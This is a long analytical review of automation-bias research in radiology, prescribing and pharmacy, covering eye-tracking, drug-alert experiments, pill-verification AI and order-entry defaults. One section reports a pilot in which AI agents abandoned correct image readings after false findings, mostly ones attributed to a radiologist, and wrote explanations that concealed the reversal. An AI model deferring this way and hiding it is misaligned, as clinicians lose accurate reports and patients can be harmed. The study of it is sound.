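News coverage disagrees about which cases had the shorter fixations. AuntMinnie assigns them to the missed cancers. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, repeats this version and says that the readers' visual search contracted on the cases that contained cancer. But the team's own conference abstract assigns the shorter fixations to the false alarms, and Hall quotes a passage from the *Radiology* paper that describes "a quicker, more superficial review" of false-positive prompts. So readers paused less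 often when the AI had missed a cancer, and more briefly when it had raised a false alarm. (Hall prints the durations as 54 and 56 seconds, which would be a very long time to stare at one spot.)

The mistaken version is simpler, because in it the absence of an AI mark affects both how often and how long readers look. The actual changes are also small, about 6% in the rate of fixations and 4% in their length. Taib and colleagues think readers overlooked lesions because they searched less, but a 6% drop seems too small to explain the loss of nearly half the cancers unless it was concentrated in the areas containing them. A fixation rate for the whole case can't show whether a reader looked at the tumour. She might never have looked at it, or she might have seen it and decided it was harmless because the AI hadn't marked it.

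A second eye-tracking experiment recorded where 12 radiologists looked as they read 150 examinations with and without the AI system Transpara (Gommers et al., 2025, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*). With AI, the radiologists spent more fixation time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and they detected cancer more accurately.

RSNA (2025), the radiology society that publishes the journal, reports no evidence of a difference in sensitivity, specificity or reading time. Accuracy can still improve if it is measured by how well readers rank the cases, as with AUC, rather than by where they set the threshold for recall. Readers may therefore have separated worrying cases from harmless ones more clearly without measurably changing which patients they recalled.

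RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* describes the AI's marks as visual cues that guide attention. Low scores seemed to reassure the radiologists, while high scores prompted a more careful look. This is efficient when the AI is right, but when it is wrong, the tumour lies in the part of the breast that now gets less attention. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports the Gommers team's concern that redirecting gaze could encourage automation bias.

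Taib and colleagues found that correct AI suggestions did not alter fixation behaviour. This seems to contradict the finding above, but the teams may have measured different things. A reader can pause just as often and for just as long while looking in different places. If that happened, measuring the rate and length of fixations would miss a prompt's most important effect, which is to change where the reader looks.

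Eye-tracking also can't show why a reader changed her mind. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents gave their reasons for revising a mammogram reading after seeing the AI's output. Their reasons for changing the BI-RADS category were split fairly evenly among noticing something they had overlooked, trusting the AI more than their first judgement, and other or unclear reasons. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason. A count of recalls would not include these changes in confidence, though a more confident reader is presumably less likely to ask a colleague or look again.

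### Earlier experiments and the effect of experience

The problem predates current AI. Computer-aided detection (CAD), an earlier generation of software, also marked suspicious regions on mammograms. In 2004, Alberdi and colleagues studied incorrect CAD output, including cases where the software failed to show a prompt when it should have. According to Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, Alberdi's team found that incorrect output made readers miss cancers they had read correctly unaided. In this sense, Nottingham's main result replicates that finding with better software.

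The history of CAD is also a reason to be cautious about relying on laboratory results for software tested on its own. According to Pesapane, American clinics adopted CAD widely and were paid for using it before studies of hundreds of thousands of women failed to find the expected benefit. Roy and colleagues cite one of the large studies, by Fenton and colleagues in 2007, which found an AUC of 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without it.

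Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested more explicit advice. They asked 27 radiologists to assign BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms, with a suggested category for each one. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The radiologists believed a new AI product had made the suggestions, but the researchers had simulated it.

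| Radiologists | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These drops look much larger than the one in Nottingham, but they measure something different. Dratsch and colleagues compared readings made with right and wrong suggestions but had no unaided figure, so an unknown part of each gap may come from right suggestions having helped. Picking the exact BI-RADS category is also harder than deciding whether to recall a woman. A radiologist who chose "probably benign" when the correct answer was "benign" counted as wrong, even though no cancer was missed.

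The experiment still shows that radiologists can follow false alarms rather than dismiss them. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* reports that inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow the AI when it wrongly suggested a higher category, with an average bias score of 4 compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced. One likely reason the Nottingham results differed is that Dratsch's readers saw a proposed conclusion, while the Nottingham readers saw marks that sometimes had quite low scores. The Nottingham readers were also experienced.

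A small experiment supports the second explanation. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in artery walls, on MRI scans of the brain's arteries. Some of the AI's false alarms marked harmless variations in anatomy, such as a funnel-shaped widening where a small artery begins. Inexperienced readers called these cases unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI and only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. With only 30 readings per group in each condition, the lack of change among very experienced readers is a weak result, but the trend across the three groups is clear enough.

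Other, equally small experiments had similar results. A simulation with six breast radiologists, reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, found a bias rate of 41.7% in the least experienced group and 30.0% in the most experienced. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study in which ten readers worked through 100 chest-imaging cases with a language model. Based on the results, the researchers suggested that expertise may protect against persuasive but incorrect rationales.

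Experts are vulnerable too. The very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment still got more than half of the wrongly advised cases wrong, and the Nottingham readers lost 32 points despite their long careers. A 2013 analysis by Povyakalo and colleagues, summarised by Roy and colleagues, found that CAD harmed the best readers most. It lowered sensitivity by 14.5 percentage points for the six readers who were best at telling cancers from healthy breasts, and raised it by 1.6 points for those who were worst.

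These results conflict less than they appear to, because experience seems to help more with false marks than with missing ones. An expert can recognise that a marked artery is a normal variation and dismiss the mark, but when the software misses a tumour, there is no mark to assess. Highly skilled readers also gain little from correct prompts, because they would have found most of those cancers themselves, so they have more to lose from relying on the software. The evidence is too limited to settle this, partly because years of experience and diagnostic skill are not the same thing, but it suggests that a hospital shouldn't count on senior staff to catch the AI's omissions.

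### Is the bias about automation or about advice?

None of the experiments on mammograms can show that people defer to wrong AI advice because it comes from a machine, since a colleague might mislead a radiologist just as easily. Testing this requires an experiment that keeps the advice the same and changes its source.

In a 2021 experiment by Gaube and colleagues, people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Roy and colleagues report that clinicians were significantly less accurate when the advice was wrong, whichever label it carried. If the harm depended on a special deference to machines, the AI label should have made it worse. The result fits the general research on weight of advice, which mostly used human advisers. It also matters for interpreting Dratsch's experiment, because the researchers there presented their own suggestions as an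 AI's.

Other studies have found that the source of advice can matter, though they disagree about the direction. Roy and colleagues cite work in which people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, work in which people rely on algorithms more than on other people, and a study in which people penalised machine experts more than human ones for the same error rate. Gaube's participants may have had little opportunity to develop either reaction, because they saw only a label on the advice and had not spent months watching the system succeed or fail.

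Software also differs from a human adviser in ways that a label can't reproduce. It examines every case, so the absence of a mark is informative, whereas a colleague who hasn't commented on a scan usually hasn't seen it. Its reliability can also change without warning. Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist at the Medical University of Vienna, wrote in an editorial on the Nottingham experiment that even experienced radiologists used to good AI performance might overlook a change after an update to the software or the mammography machine. Hall quotes her recommendation that each institution regularly test its AI on a separate set of cases representative of its own patients.

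Following a wrong positive claim seems to be a weakness in how people handle advice generally, and Gaube's result is decent evidence for that. Missing a cancer because no mark appeared probably depends more on automation, since it requires the reader to expect the system to check everything. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same marks and omissions, and telling one group that a radiologist had reviewed every image. If both groups missed the same cancers, the cause would be reliance on any second reader, and replacing the software with a person would not remove it.

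### The same test on AI agents

In August 2026, Roy and colleagues ran a version of the source comparison with AI agents in place of clinicians. These agents are language models that can call other software, such as an image-analysis tool, and use the results in their answers. The pilot tested four of Anthropic's Claude models on 20 yes-or-no questions about radiology images.

Each agent first answered from the image alone. The researchers then gave it a false finding, made by reversing the correct answer, and asked again. In one condition, the finding came from an image-analysis tool that the agent could call. In the other, it came as a sentence attributed to a radiologist. The researchers measured the share of initially correct answers that the agent abandoned, so every counted error was an error of commission.

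| Model | Correct answers abandoned after the tool's false finding | Correct answers abandoned after the "radiologist's" false finding |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 of 13 | 10 of 13 |

Following Gaube, Roy and colleagues had predicted that the models would defer equally to the tool and the radiologist. Instead, the three larger models deferred much more often to the opinion attributed to the radiologist. Whenever any model deferred to the tool on a case, it also deferred to the attributed opinion.

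The experiment can't establish that the models respect human authority. The tool's finding was structured data that the agent had requested, while the radiologist's was ordinary text in the conversation, much like a claim from the user. The models may simply have been agreeing with the user, as language models are known to do. The experiment lacked two conditions that would help separate these explanations, a machine's finding that arrives as conversation text and a radiologist's finding that the agent retrieves through a tool.

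The low numbers in the tool column also overstate how well the models resist false findings. Sonnet 5 called the tool in only 8 of its 15 cases, so it never saw the false finding in the other seven. It accepted the false finding in three of the eight cases where it saw it. Opus 5 gave the same answer in 16 of 18 cases whether the tool's finding was true or false. In the terms used for clinicians, it gave the tool almost no weight, which protected it from false findings but also kept it from benefiting much from true ones.

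In a separate condition, Roy and colleagues told the agents to check automated findings against the image. Haiku 4.5 then abandoned 50% of its correct answers instead of 83%, and the rate also fell for both Sonnet models, but none of these changes was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The pilot stopped at 20 of a planned 251 cases, and all four models came from one company. The percentages are therefore poor estimates of how often deployed agents would fail, and they don't measure how radiologists behave.

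When the agents abandoned a correct answer, their written explanations almost never noted the conflict with the finding they had received. In one case, Opus 5 first described the curve of the patient's diaphragm as normal, then reported "loss of the normal diaphragmatic dome contour" after reading the radiologist's supposed opinion. A supervising clinician who saw only the final explanation would see an apparently confident reading and wouldn't know that the agent had described the same image differently before reading that opinion.

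## What do prescribers and pharmacists do when the software is wrong?

Prescribing software can miss a dangerous order or warn about a safe one. False marks on healthy breasts did not mislead the Nottingham readers. But in the first experiment to test drug alerts for automation bias, prescribers did much worse with false warnings.

### Medical students and drug alerts

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) reports on 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree, who would soon be prescribing as junior hospital doctors. Each student was given nine invented patients, each with a short history and a list of three or eight medicines to order, one of which was dangerous for that patient. A pharmacist rated one of the nine errors as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant.

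The ordering software gave correct alerts for three patients, incorrect alerts for three and none for the other three. When the alerts were incorrect, the software gave no warning about the dangerous medicine and a false warning about a safe one. Students could drop the medicine or override the alert by giving a reason, and the alert linked directly to a standard drug reference. The researchers had told students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and had told them to always double-check.

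| Software | Dangerous medicines prescribed | Safe medicines wrongly withheld |
|---|---|---|
| No alerts | 159 of 324 (49.1%) | 24 of 324 (7.4%) |
| Correct alerts | 28 of 338 (8.3%) | 18 of 338 (5.3%) |
| Incorrect alerts | 277 of 356 (77.8%) | 229 of 356 (64.3%) |

The bottom row seems to show that missing alerts did more harm than false ones. But students missed half of the dangerous medicines without any software, whereas they rarely withheld a safe medicine unprompted. Subtracting the top row leaves an omission effect of 28.7 percentage points and a commission effect of 56.9. (The paper's headline figure, that incorrect alerts raised prescribing errors by 86.6%, is a relative increase in the total count, from 320 to 597.)

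Trust in a system that gives no alert may not be the only cause of the omission effect. The missing alert always came with a false one, so a student who had just dealt with the false alert could easily have thought that the problem with that list was solved. Every list contained exactly one real error, which would have encouraged that assumption after the first few patients. Testing the missing alert without a false one would show how much of the 28.7 points comes from the missing alert itself.

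Even so, software that missed many errors could still do more good than harm on this measure. Students missed 8.3% of the dangerous medicines that the software flagged and 77.8% of those that it didn't. If those rates held, software that flagged more than about 41% of dangerous medicines would leave fewer errors than no software. The rates might not hold, since students who knew that the software missed most errors would presumably check more carefully. The calculation also ignores safe medicines that patients would not get because of false alerts.

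Lyell and colleagues expected interruptions and longer lists to make the bias worse. In some scenarios, they interrupted students who were reading about a drug and asked them to calculate a dose. Neither the interruptions nor the longer lists had a detectable effect on automation bias, which counts somewhat against the view that people miss the software's errors mainly when they are handling several tasks at once. The interruption was mild, though, because the half-finished order stayed on the screen and students could easily resume it, which is harder on a busy ward.

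Most of the students rated their knowledge of medicines as only fair, and only seven of the 120 had any training in electronic prescribing. They also knew that no patient would be harmed. The experiment is good evidence that new doctors would be vulnerable to automation bias, but the size of the effect might be quite different among experienced prescribers.

### Doctors who changed their prescriptions

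In an earlier experiment, reported in the doctoral thesis *Automation bias and prescribing decision support*, Goddard (2012) asked 26 British general practitioners to prescribe for 20 simulated patients. For each patient, they gave an answer, saw the software's advice and answered again. The advice was right 70% of the time. Across the 520 cases, accuracy rose from 50.4% before the advice to 58.3% after it. Doctors replaced a wrong answer with a right one in 13.1% of cases, and a right answer with a wrong one in 5.2%.

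The second figure sounds small because it counts every case, including those where the advice was right. Wrong advice appeared in about 156 cases. Randomisation should roughly ensure that doctors were as accurate beforehand in those cases as in the others. If so, they began with the right answer in about 79 of them and abandoned it in 27, or 34%. By the same reasoning, they began with a wrong answer in about 180 of the cases with right advice and corrected 68, or 38%. So the doctors moved towards bad advice almost as readily as towards good advice, and their accuracy improved mainly because the software was right more often than wrong.

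These percentages are rough, and Goddard warns that there were too few harmful switches to analyse easily. Doctors with less clinical experience switched more often but did not make significantly more harmful switches. Goddard also planned to test time pressure, but too few doctors responded. In 2014 she and her colleagues published a journal paper on general practitioners, apparently from the same experiment. According to Lyell and colleagues, harder cases in that study lowered accuracy before the doctors saw the advice but did not affect errors of commission.

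Later work with practising clinicians has been more encouraging. CAMO-Net's *How AI decision support influences antibiotic prescribing* (2025) summarises an experiment in which 42 clinicians from 23 UK hospitals, including consultants, trainees and pharmacists, decided whether patients on intravenous antibiotics could safely change to tablets. In most cases their decisions were similar with and without the AI, and they could identify and ignore incorrect recommendations. But they were significantly more likely to follow the AI when it advised against changing to tablets.

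CAMO-Net says the result challenges concerns about automation bias. That is reasonable for the incorrect recommendations in this experiment, but the clinicians' decisions barely changed, so the result is little evidence that they can tell good advice from bad. A tool that people largely disregard can't mislead or help them much. The exception also deserves more concern than the summary gives it. Leaving a patient on a drip feels like the safe choice, and the clinicians described a culture of caution in interviews. If the AI wrongly advised against switching to tablets, they would probably be slow to object, and the patient would stay on intravenous treatment unnecessarily.

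Lyell's students may have reasoned similarly. Withholding a medicine after a warning feels safer than prescribing it, even when the patient needs it. A false alert is therefore easier to accept than a false mark on a mammogram, because recalling a healthy woman clearly burdens both her and the clinic.

Defaulting to caution is harder in intensive care, because too little treatment can be as dangerous as too much. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* describes a simulation in which doctors set doses of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), then saw an AI's suggestion, which was sometimes unsafe. They changed a dose in 105 of 228 trials, or 46%. Their first doses had varied widely even though they had the same information, so a change might have brought an unusual dose closer to normal practice rather than being an error. Doctors whose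 first doses were far from the average were not significantly more likely to accept an unsafe suggestion, which is some evidence that unusual prescribing and deference to the AI are separate problems.

### Pharmacists checking pills

The best experiment on pharmacists studied dispensing verification, the final check of the prepared medicine. Corey Lester's group at the University of Michigan trained an AI model to identify pills from photographs. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025), 30 American pharmacists compared a photograph of a filled bottle with a reference image and accepted or rejected the bottle. Each did 100 checks alone and 100 with the AI, in random order.

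Half of the pharmacists saw four boxes that showed whether the pill's imprint, colour, shape and score line matched. Four green boxes meant "accept", and anything else meant "reject". The other half also saw a histogram of 50 predictions from the model, which indicated how certain it was. The model was normally 98.5% accurate, but the researchers selected images that gave it many more errors. In the 100 checks, it correctly passed 60 bottles, correctly rejected 22, wrongly rejected 16 and wrongly passed two. Its advice was therefore right 82 times. (The paper gives 79%, because in three trials the model misidentified the pill but still correctly rejected the bottle.)

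| Situation | Correct decisions without AI | With boxes only | With boxes and histogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong pills, AI says reject | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong pills, AI says accept | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right pills, AI says accept | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right pills, AI says reject | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

The last row shows the clearest sign of automation bias. False rejections by the AI lowered pharmacists' accuracy by 13 percentage points with the boxes and by eight with the histogram. This commission effect is much smaller than the 57-point effect among Lyell's students. Pharmacists still accepted more than four in five of the bottles that the AI wrongly rejected.

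Experience could explain some of the difference, but so could the ease of checking. A pharmacist who sees a red box next to "imprint" can compare the two photographs within seconds, while a student who sees a false interaction alert has to find the relevant passage in the drug reference and decide whether it applies to this patient. The contrast between the two experiments is consistent with Lyell and colleagues' suggestion that automation bias may depend on how complicated it is to verify the software's output.

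Pharmacists did seem to check. When the AI wrongly rejected correct pills, they took 9.3 seconds with the boxes and 7.6 with the histogram, compared with 6.3 and 5.4 seconds when it correctly rejected wrong ones. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* (Tsai, Kim and colleagues, 2025) analysed eye movements from what appears to be the same experiment. Unhelpful advice made pharmacists look longer at the photographs. The AI's display drew 19% to 26% of their fixations, but they did not look at the filled bottle any less often. This differs from automation bias in Mosier's sense, where the cue replaces the search for information.

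Lester and colleagues conclude that the histogram protects against the more dangerous error, in which the AI approves the wrong pills. They have very little evidence for this. Each pharmacist saw only two such bottles, so each group made 30 decisions about them. The pharmacists with the histogram got 25 right (83.3%) and those without it got 23 (76.7%). That difference could easily be chance, and so could the gap between either group and the 81.2% that pharmacists achieved alone.

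The histogram's effect on the other bottles is better supported. Adding up all 100 checks gives these averages:

| | Without AI | With boxes only | With boxes and histogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong pills passed, out of 24 bottles | 4.5 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Right pills rejected, out of 76 bottles | 4.1 | 3.5 | 5.7 |

Overall accuracy was highest with the boxes alone (94.2%, compared with 93.1% with the histogram and 91.3% without AI), but fewer wrong pills got through with the histogram. Most pharmacists would probably accept two more unnecessary checks to prevent one wrong drug from reaching a patient. However, 24% of the bottles in the experiment were wrong, while a meta-analysis that the team cites puts dispensing errors at 1.5% of prescriptions. At that lower rate, there would be many more unnecessary checks for each error prevented.

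The comparison with unaided work also has a flaw. Pharmacists saw different bottles in the two halves of the experiment, in a fixed order within each half. If the unaided set happened to be harder, some of the AI's apparent benefit came from the choice of images. Both AI groups saw the same bottles, so this doesn't affect the comparison between them.

### How trust changes after an error

The same pharmacists rated their trust in the AI after every check. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Marshall and colleagues, 2025) found that an error reduced trust by more than a correct recommendation increased it. Pharmacists who saw the histogram ended with more trust in the AI, but the reported p-value of .04 fits only a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about .07.

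In September 2026, the group published a second experiment with 50 pharmacists. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) mainly compared different times for showing the advice, and measured trust on a scale from 0 to 100. On average, a wrong recommendation changed trust by 15.8 points and a correct one by 3.0. Both changes became smaller as pharmacists gained experience with the system.

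It is less clear which error damages trust most. The paper reports the largest falls in trust when the AI wrongly rejected the right pills. But the study was designed to give each pharmacist 16 of these cases in each set of 100, or about 800 in all, and the results table lists only 76 for the condition where the AI gave its advice first. The row labelled as wrong pills that the AI passed has 800. The labels may be swapped, in which case pharmacists lost the most trust when the AI passed the wrong drug. That would make more sense, since that error could harm a patient.

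A large loss of trust after each error should protect pharmacists from deferring too much only if they learn of the errors. In both experiments, a message after each check with the AI told the pharmacist whether her decision had been correct. Nobody tells her this in a working pharmacy. If the software passes the wrong pills and she agrees, she may find out only when the patient complains or falls ill, and perhaps never. She would see the false alarms, because she investigates them, but few of the misses. Over time she might come to believe that the software raises too many false alarms but rarely passes the wrong pills.

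### Language models that review prescriptions

Language models can process a patient's whole record, while most existing medication software applies fixed rules to individual orders. The models therefore have more chances to find a real problem, but they can also be wrong in more ways. Much of the research still tests the models by themselves. Huang, Sun and Liu (2026), in *Performance of large language models in prescription review*, for instance, gave five models 100 prescriptions from a Chinese competition for pharmacists. Such tests don't measure whether a pharmacist would notice a model's mistakes.

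In *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025) asked six pharmacists in Singapore to find 91 medication problems planted in 40 invented hospital cases. The pharmacists identified 46% of the problems alone and 61% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now several generations old. The differences between pharmacists alone, the model alone and the two together were not statistically significant (p = 0.38), which is unsurprising with only six pharmacists. Of the problems that could cause serious harm, the model caught 52% by itself and the pharmacists caught 66% with its help.

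Dosing was the exception, with pharmacists finding 52% of the inappropriate doses alone but only 43% with the model. Ong and colleagues point out that dosing practice varies between regions and institutions, and that the model's training data were not limited to current dosing guidelines. If the model accepted a dose that was wrong for a Singapore hospital, a pharmacist may have accepted it as well. The drop of nine percentage points looks like an omission effect, but it might also be noise. The researchers planted errors in the prescriptions but did not alter the model's advice, so the experiment did not compare pharmacists' responses to right and wrong advice on similar cases.

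A more recent experiment, *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026), had much stronger results. It used 213 real prescriptions from a Chinese teaching hospital, 62 of which an expert panel judged inappropriate. Two junior pharmacists, each with one or two years of experience, reviewed some of the prescriptions alone and the others with Qwen3-14B, an open model running on the hospital's server. For each drug, the system added the relevant parts of the package insert to the model's instructions.

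The pharmacists found 34 of the 62 inappropriate prescriptions (55%) without the model and 61 (98%) with it. Their specificity was about the same, at 94% without the model and 97% with it, and their average review time fell from 2.3 minutes to 1.1 when they used it.

By itself, the model flagged all 62 inappropriate prescriptions and 15 of the 151 appropriate ones. Pharmacists working with the model flagged only five appropriate prescriptions, so they must have rejected at least ten of its 15 false alarms. They missed one inappropriate prescription. This is close to ideal use of a tool that raises many false alarms but misses no real problems. Each alert quoted the package insert, which probably made it easy to check.

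But because the model missed nothing, the experiment didn't test how pharmacists perform when the software overlooks an error, which is when Lyell's students and the Nottingham readers did badly. A review that takes half as long may leave less time to look for problems the model hasn't flagged. That did no harm on these prescriptions, but it could do a good deal of harm in a clinic where the model overlooked some errors. The sample also contained no clinically significant drug interactions, so the experiment can't show how well a pharmacist working with the model would catch them, which is one of the main jobs of medication software. And since a different pharmacist reviewed each prescription in each condition, differences between just two people affect the comparison.

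Language models might also mislead people more than older software does, because they give wrong advice in fluent, confident sentences. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this a plausible concern but notes that the studies it reviewed did not test it directly. A good test would apply Lyell's design to a language model's review of a prescription. Researchers would change one recommendation or delete one warning, then compare pharmacists who see the altered review with others who see the original or none.

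### How the software comes to be wrong

Experimenters choose their errors and scatter them among correct advice, but in a working hospital one fault can cause the same kind of error for many patients. An interaction checker needs a list of the patient's medicines, a code for each one and a table of dangerous combinations. If an outside pharmacy's records stop arriving, the checker may compare a new prescription with an incomplete list and give no alert. The fault continues for every affected patient until someone notices that alerts have become rarer.

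Decision-support alerts are known to fail in live systems. Lyell and colleagues cite a 2016 case series and survey of malfunctions by Wright and colleagues as evidence of such failures.

Liu and colleagues describe a similar weak point in their own system, which finds each package insert by matching the drug's code. The match could fail if the hospital's records code the drug inconsistently or if its brand and generic names differ. When that happens, the system reports that it has no information on the drug and sends the prescription for manual review. This precaution is sensible because a blank screen would not show the pharmacist that the software hadn't checked the drug.

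The package inserts also reduced the model's own errors. Without them, the model contradicted the insert or established guidance at least once in 42 of the 213 prescriptions; with them, it did so in ten. These remaining errors are harder to guard against than a failed match because the software cannot label them.

Other errors arise because the software and the person find the same things difficult. In the second Michigan experiment, 93% of the AI's misidentifications were between pills of the same colour and shape. A tired pharmacist would presumably confuse those pills too, so her agreement is weaker evidence that the AI is right than it seems.

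Even software with complete data can give the wrong advice if its rule doesn't suit the patient, as with the child who needed an unusually high dose of potassium. The way the software presents an order can also cause mistakes. Prescribers interviewed for *A qualitative study of prescribing errors among multi-professional prescribers* named crowded medicine lists, unsuitable default doses and their own over-reliance on the system as sources of error.

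### Gaps in the pharmacy evidence

The evidence on pharmacists is weakest for errors of omission. The Nottingham readers, working with the AI, made 140 readings in total of cancers that it had missed. The 30 pharmacists in the first Michigan experiment made only 60 decisions in total about wrong pills that the AI had passed, and Liu's two pharmacists made none about problems that the model had missed. The best estimate of the omission effect among these experiments is therefore the 28.7 points from Lyell's students, who were not yet qualified.

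The research also provides little evidence about the effect of experience. Among radiologists, experience seemed to protect more against false marks than against missing ones. Liu's two pharmacists were both juniors, and Ong's six were four juniors and two seniors, which is too few to compare. Pharmacists might show the same pattern, but expertise in drug interactions relies more on remembered facts than on visual skill, and the two may not fail in the same way.

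Radiology has also tested AI on large numbers of real patients, as in the MASAI trial. None of the pharmacy experiments described here measured harm to patients, and in most of them the researchers or an expert panel decided the correct answer. A wrong drug would sometimes have had no effect, and another panel might have accepted a disputed dose.

*The Risks to Patients Associated with Using Artificial Intelligence Tools*, a scoping review of AI in pharmacy practice, suggests that this is a wider problem. Of the 1,733 papers it examined, 265 mentioned risks to patients, and only 84 gave them more than a few words or sentences. The risks were theoretical or potential, and the papers gave no details of harm to actual people. Harm may be rare, but pharmacies would also have trouble detecting it, because when a patient becomes ill after a missed drug interaction, their existing illness may simply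 appear to have worsened.

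## How do defaults, alerts and risk scores steer prescribing?

Defaults in ordering software can change a prescription without the doctor thinking about them. If the form for a statin already shows a 90-day supply, a doctor who signs it unchanged prescribes 90 days of tablets. The false alerts in Lyell's experiment affected prescribing only when students read them and acted on them. Both defaults and alerts can lead to errors that reach the patient, but they need different remedies.

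### From list order to hard stops

The table arranges five common devices by how much effort it takes to depart from them.

| Device | Example | What the doctor must do to depart from it |
|---|---|---|
| List order | One anticoagulant at the top of the list | Read further and click another |
| Pre-selected default | The generic version of a drug already ticked | Notice the tick and select the brand instead |
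| Pre-filled quantity | 30 opioid tablets already entered | Delete the number, decide on another and type it |
| Interruptive alert | A warning about ibuprofen covers the order form | Close the warning, sometimes after giving a reason |
| Hard stop | The system will not process the order | Obtain an exception, usually by phoning the pharmacy |

An alert takes more work to get past than a ticked box, but it doesn't reliably have more influence, because a doctor who sees dozens a day learns to close them without reading. *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a US government review of 33 articles, found that clinicians override alerts at high rates, and that whether they are right to do so depends largely on the type of alert. The review still found moderate evidence that medication software reduces errors and weaker evidence that it reduces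 injuries from drugs, though the evidence on injuries was stronger for improved or targeted alerts. Researchers had generally measured benefits in some studies and harms such as overdependence on alerts in others, so the reviewers could not easily estimate the net effect.

A default, by contrast, takes effect when nobody is paying attention. Doctors did not have to do anything to go along with the change that raised 90-day statin prescriptions by 20 percentage points. Penn LDI gives no starting rate or comparison group for that result, so it isn't clear how many doctors still chose a shorter supply or whether prescriptions were already getting longer. Another project presented at the same 2025 symposium significantly increased the number of completed mammograms by preparing orders in advance and sending text messages to patients. The prepared orders may have contributed less to that increase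 than the messages.

A pre-filled quantity is both a default and an anchor. With a ticked box, the doctor either accepts the suggested drug or doesn't, but a pre-filled number can influence even a doctor who changes it. Suppose a doctor would have prescribed 12 opioid tablets on a blank form. She sees 30, thinks it too many, and enters 20. She has moved 8 tablets across the 18-tablet gap between her own figure and the software's, which gives a weight of advice of 0.44, even though the default was not offered as advice. A hospital that counted only unchanged defaults would record her as unaffected.

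The same pull makes low default quantities attractive to hospitals that want fewer leftover opioids in patients' homes. If the form defaults to 10 tablets, a doctor who would have prescribed 30 might prescribe 20. Some patients recovering from major surgery would then get too few, so a fair test of the lower default would have to measure their pain and return visits as well as the reduction in tablets prescribed.

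A passive alert only displays a warning, while a stronger one requires the doctor to respond before continuing. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, compared the two when doctors ordered anti-inflammatory painkillers for patients on warfarin, an anticoagulant. They ran the trial because drug interaction alerts had shown modest results, which they attributed to prescribers' low response.

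### The trial that an ethics board stopped

The same group also tested something close to a hard stop at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes the trial, which concerned warfarin and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Taking the two together makes bleeding much more likely. Pharmacists already phoned clinicians who ordered both drugs, but some kept prescribing the combination.

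From August 2006, the researchers randomised 1,971 resident doctors and nurse practitioners to that existing practice or to a pop-up window that blocked the order. The message called the combination "completely prohibited" unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. A clinician could get past the block by phoning the pharmacy or entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent one kind of pneumonia.

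The researchers counted a success whenever the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 57% of the 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% of the 148 occasions when a clinician in the control group would have triggered one. Strom and Schinnar say clinicians who saw the alert were 88% less likely to reorder, but that figure matches the reduction in the odds of reordering. The share of occasions that ended in a reorder was 43% with the alert and about 87% without it, a reduction of roughly half. The ten-minute limit may also make the alert look more effective than it was, since a pharmacist's call that changed a doctor's mind after half an hour would count as a failure.

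The alerts concerned 52 patients, and the researchers linked the intervention to lapses in the care of four of them. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient never received it as a preventive treatment. Two others had their warfarin delayed, by one day and by three. The patients' records showed no infection or clot that the lapses could have caused, but the hospital's ethics board considered the lapses serious enough to end the trial early. The board had originally been so confident in the alert that it doubted whether withholding it from the control group was ethical.

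Strom and Schinnar concede that they can't say whether the alert did more harm than good, because nobody had reviewed the records for the bleeding it was meant to prevent. They report that its effect was greatest in the first three months and then steadily declined, though the groups still differed at the end. Clinicians don't seem to have simply learned the shortcut, since they used the pneumonia reason for only seven alerts in the whole trial.

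### Inertia and trust

Automation bias may have played no part in any of the four lapses. A doctor could have been sure that her patient needed the antibiotic and still have had the order blocked. A hard stop works by compulsion, so it falls outside Thaler and Sunstein's definition of a nudge, which must be easy to avoid.

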